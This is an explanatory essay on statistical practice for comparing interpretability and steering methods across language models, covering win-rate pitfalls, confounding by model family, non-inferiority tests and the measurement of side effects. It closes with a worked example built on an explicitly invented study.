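Researchers who see a win rate want to know where the method wins. Version 1 reported that the handoff layer won most concepts in 11 of the 13 models whose attention heads each have their own keys and values, but in only 2 of the 7 whose heads share them. *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)*, Henry's summary for a wider audience, repeated the contrast as 78.3% of trials against 47.1%.

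The difference disappeared in version 2. Henry worked out how much of the change came from new models and how much from remeasuring the old ones.

| Results used | Separate keys and values | Shared keys and values | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, 20 models | 11 of 13 | 2 of 7 | 0.022 |
| Version 1 results plus six new models | 14 of 17 | 4 of 9 | 0.063 |
| Version 2, all 26 models measured again | 13 of 17 | 6 of 9 | 0.462 |

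Three of the original 20 models crossed the 50% mark when Henry reran them. On Pythia-160M, the share of concepts the method won fell from 59% to 29% with the same number of examples, and Henry can't explain why because the new run overwrote the old files. Reducing each model's result to a yes or no made the comparison more fragile. The method won nine of 17 concepts on each of two Qwen models, so one fewer win on each would have reduced the second group's count from six of nine models to four.

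Attention type was also confounded with model family. All the models with separate keys and values were Pythia, GPT-2 or OPT models, and all the others were Qwen, Mistral or Llama models. If families are the independent units, even a perfect split with three families on each side would have a one-sided p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, and adding more models from the same families would not lower it.

The appendix to version 2 lists 16 withdrawn claims, and several were explanations for why one group of models differed from another. Version 1 said the method worked better above roughly 400 to 500 million parameters, but the small models split into good and bad cases with no clear threshold. It said directions turned less in OPT models than in others, but they turn slightly more than average. It also attributed Mistral's poor result to a type of attention that this version of Mistral doesn't use.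 These claims show how easily a researcher can find a reason for a pattern that later goes away.

A subgroup claim needs a direct test of the difference between the groups, since a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other doesn't establish a difference. The paper should report how many ways of grouping the models the researchers tried, whether they planned the one reported, and how many families each group contains. Without that information, readers should treat the pattern as a hypothesis to test on new models.

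### What "matches or beats" adds

In Version 1, the method was "at least as precise" as the baseline in 268 of 391 trials (68.5%), a total that included 259 wins and nine ties. The 69.2% in Version 2 counts only wins, so the fair comparison is with Version 1's win rate of 66.2%.

Nine ties made little difference here, but when test sets are small, phrases like "matches or beats" can make a method look much better than it is. Suppose two methods each get 80% of examples right, and a team tests each on 50 examples. If the examples are independent, the two scores will be equal in about 10% of trials, so each method wins about 45% of the time and is "at least as good" as the other about 55% of the time. If the team also counts a deficit of one example as a match, that 55% rises to 65%.

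Ties are more common when both methods are tested on the same examples, because the methods tend to get the same ones right. For the second column below, we assume that the two methods differ on about one example in ten.

| What counts as success | Separate examples | Same examples |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 45% | 41% |
| At least as good | 55% | 59% |
| No more than one example worse | 65% | 75% |

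A method with no advantage could thus "match or beat" its rival in three quarters of trials. The rival could match or beat it just as often, so 50% is the wrong benchmark for this measure.

The simplest remedy is to report wins, ties and losses separately. A team that wants a single figure can add half the ties to the wins, which gives 67.4% for version 1 and averages 50% for equal methods. If the team counts narrow losses as ties, it should count narrow wins as ties too, using the same margin, so that the figure doesn't favor the method. It should set that margin before seeing the results.

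### Showing that a method is no worse

Sometimes a paper only needs to claim that a new method is as accurate as an existing one, for example when a new probe is much faster to fit. A non-significant difference doesn't support this claim, because a small or noisy study will find no significant difference between almost any two methods. The appropriate tool is a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to compare a cheaper or safer drug with an established one.

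The team first sets a margin, the largest drop in performance it would accept. It then estimates the mean difference between the new method and the old one, with a 95% interval, and declares the new method non-inferior only if the whole interval lies above minus the margin. If a new probe's accuracy is 0.5 points lower on average, with an interval from −1.8 to +0.8, the probe passes with a margin of 2 points but not with a margin of 1, because a drop of 1.8 points is still plausible. Since the margin can decide the outcome, choosing it after seeing the results invalidates the test.

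Henry compared difference of means with delta-PCA, which takes the main direction of the differences between paired activations. Before writing the code for delta-PCA, he decided to call the two methods equivalent in practice if the average gap in AUROC was below 0.01 and its interval stayed within 0.02 of zero. Across six models, difference of means was better by an average of 0.0071, with an interval from 0.0033 to 0.0111. It won in all six, so a win rate over models would have been 100%, even though the methods were equivalent by his rule.

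Methods that are equivalent on average can still differ in individual comparisons. In about an eighth of the comparisons, the two methods produced clearly different directions, and delta-PCA was worse by 0.139 in those cases. A team that plans to use a method on a particular concept should look at these cases as well as the mean.

### Four summaries and when to use them

For most studies, the best main result is a mean difference with a confidence interval clustered by model or family. The team averages the differences over all concepts within each model, then computes an ordinary t-interval from the model averages, so 12 models give 12 data points. If the models come from a few families and the claim is about new families, the team should average again within each family. It can also resample whole models or families with replacement, but this tends to give intervals that are too narrow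 when there are fewer than about ten groups. The mean suits scores whose units have a clear meaning, such as percentage points of accuracy.

A Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a good supplement when a few models have extreme scores. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends it for comparing two methods across many datasets, and models can take the place of datasets. The team ranks the models by the size of the difference, ignoring its sign, and adds up the ranks of the models where the new method did better. GPT-2 medium's −145 points would count only as the largest difference. The test doesn't measure how much better a method is, and it needs at least six models to reach p < 0.05 in a two-sided test, because the smallest possible p-value with five models is 2/32, or 0.0625.

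The probability of improvement suits studies that run each method several times with different random seeds. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) proposed it for reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. For each task, a researcher compares every run of the new method with every run of the old one and finds the share of pairs the new method wins, counting ties as half. The researcher then averages these shares over tasks. Suppose that on one task, three runs of a new probe score 0.72, 0.75 and 0.80, and three runs of the baseline score 0.70, 0.74 and 0.76. The new probe wins six of the nine pairs, or 67%. This measure improves on a simple win rate because one lucky run can't decide a trial, but it still ignores the size of the wins. If the claim is about new models, the interval also has to allow for differences between models, not only between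 runs.

A mixed model, a regression that treats models and concepts as random draws, is the most flexible choice. It is best when a claim covers both new models and new concepts, or when some trials are missing. For instance, Henry's original depth control covered 17 concepts in some models and 10 in others, because many trials had no suitable control layer. A simple count gives more weight to models with more usable trials. However, a mixed model still requires more than two or three families.

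These choices should not depend on the results. When Henry excluded four models with known measurement problems, a Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.037 on win rates and p = 0.104 on median differences. Someone who chose between the two after seeing the p-values could report whichever suited their argument.

### Wins that damage something else

A method can win on its target and still make a model worse. For example, a steering vector that makes every reply sound cheerful would get a high cheerfulness score even if the model could no longer add numbers.

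In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics that measures both. One metric scores how strongly replies express the target concept, from 0 to 2. Others cover fluency, relevance to the request, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to attempts to bypass safety training. The rest test whether steering works in other languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

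The study tested 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, with up to 500 concepts. No method that edits activations expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more overall damage, in either model. In Gemma-2-9B, one learned method raised the concept score by 1.30 points but lowered the model's other abilities by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Some of these methods had beaten prompting on earlier benchmarks that included fewer measures of damage.

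Stronger steering generally caused more damage and had a larger effect on the target. A win rate at one strength may therefore favour whichever method the researchers applied more strongly. Yang and colleagues plot concept expression against damage over a range of strengths, and a method is better only if it produces more concept expression for the same damage. A team that can't run the full range could adjust both methods to the same concept score and compare the damage.

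The evidence comes from one model family, and the overall measure of damage depends on how much weight each ability gets. For methods that act on a single layer, the researchers steered both models at layer 20, which is a relative depth of 0.77 in the smaller model and 0.48 in the larger. Differences between the two sizes could therefore come from depth. The general lesson about side effects doesn't depend on these details. A team should choose a few abilities that its method might harm, measure them in every trial, and set the largest loss it will accept.

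### A results table and its sentence

Suppose the team from the invented study extends its work to test 20 concepts on each of 12 models, two from each of six families, for 240 trials. It tunes the new steering method and difference of means with equal effort, on separate validation prompts. The main score is the share of replies that show the concept. The team also measures accuracy on general-knowledge questions while steering, and decides beforehand to accept a loss of up to 2 percentage points.

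| Family | Wins | Ties | Losses | Replies showing the concept (points) | Knowledge accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 29 | 3 | 8 | +7.0 | −2.0 |
| Birch | 16 | 4 | 20 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Cedar | 27 | 2 | 11 | +5.5 | −1.5 |
| Elm | 24 | 5 | 11 | +4.0 | −1.0 |
| Hazel | 22 | 4 | 14 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Rowan | 26 | 3 | 11 | +4.0 | −0.5 |
| All, with 95% interval | 144 | 21 | 75 | +3.5 (0.4 to 6.6) | −1.0 (−1.7 to −0.3) |

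The last two columns give the new method's score minus the baseline's, with intervals calculated from the six family averages. The loss of knowledge is real but within the margin. The evidence for the gain is fairly weak, since a two-sided Wilcoxon test on the six families gives p = 0.06. The team chose the interval as its main result in advance, so it reports the interval first and the test as a check.

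The abstract could read: "On 20 concepts in 12 models from six families, the new method raised the share of replies showing the concept by 3.5 percentage points over an equally tuned baseline (95% interval 0.4 to 6.6, clustered by family; 144 wins, 21 ties, 75 losses). But it did worse in the Birch family and lowered knowledge accuracy by 1.0 point overall."
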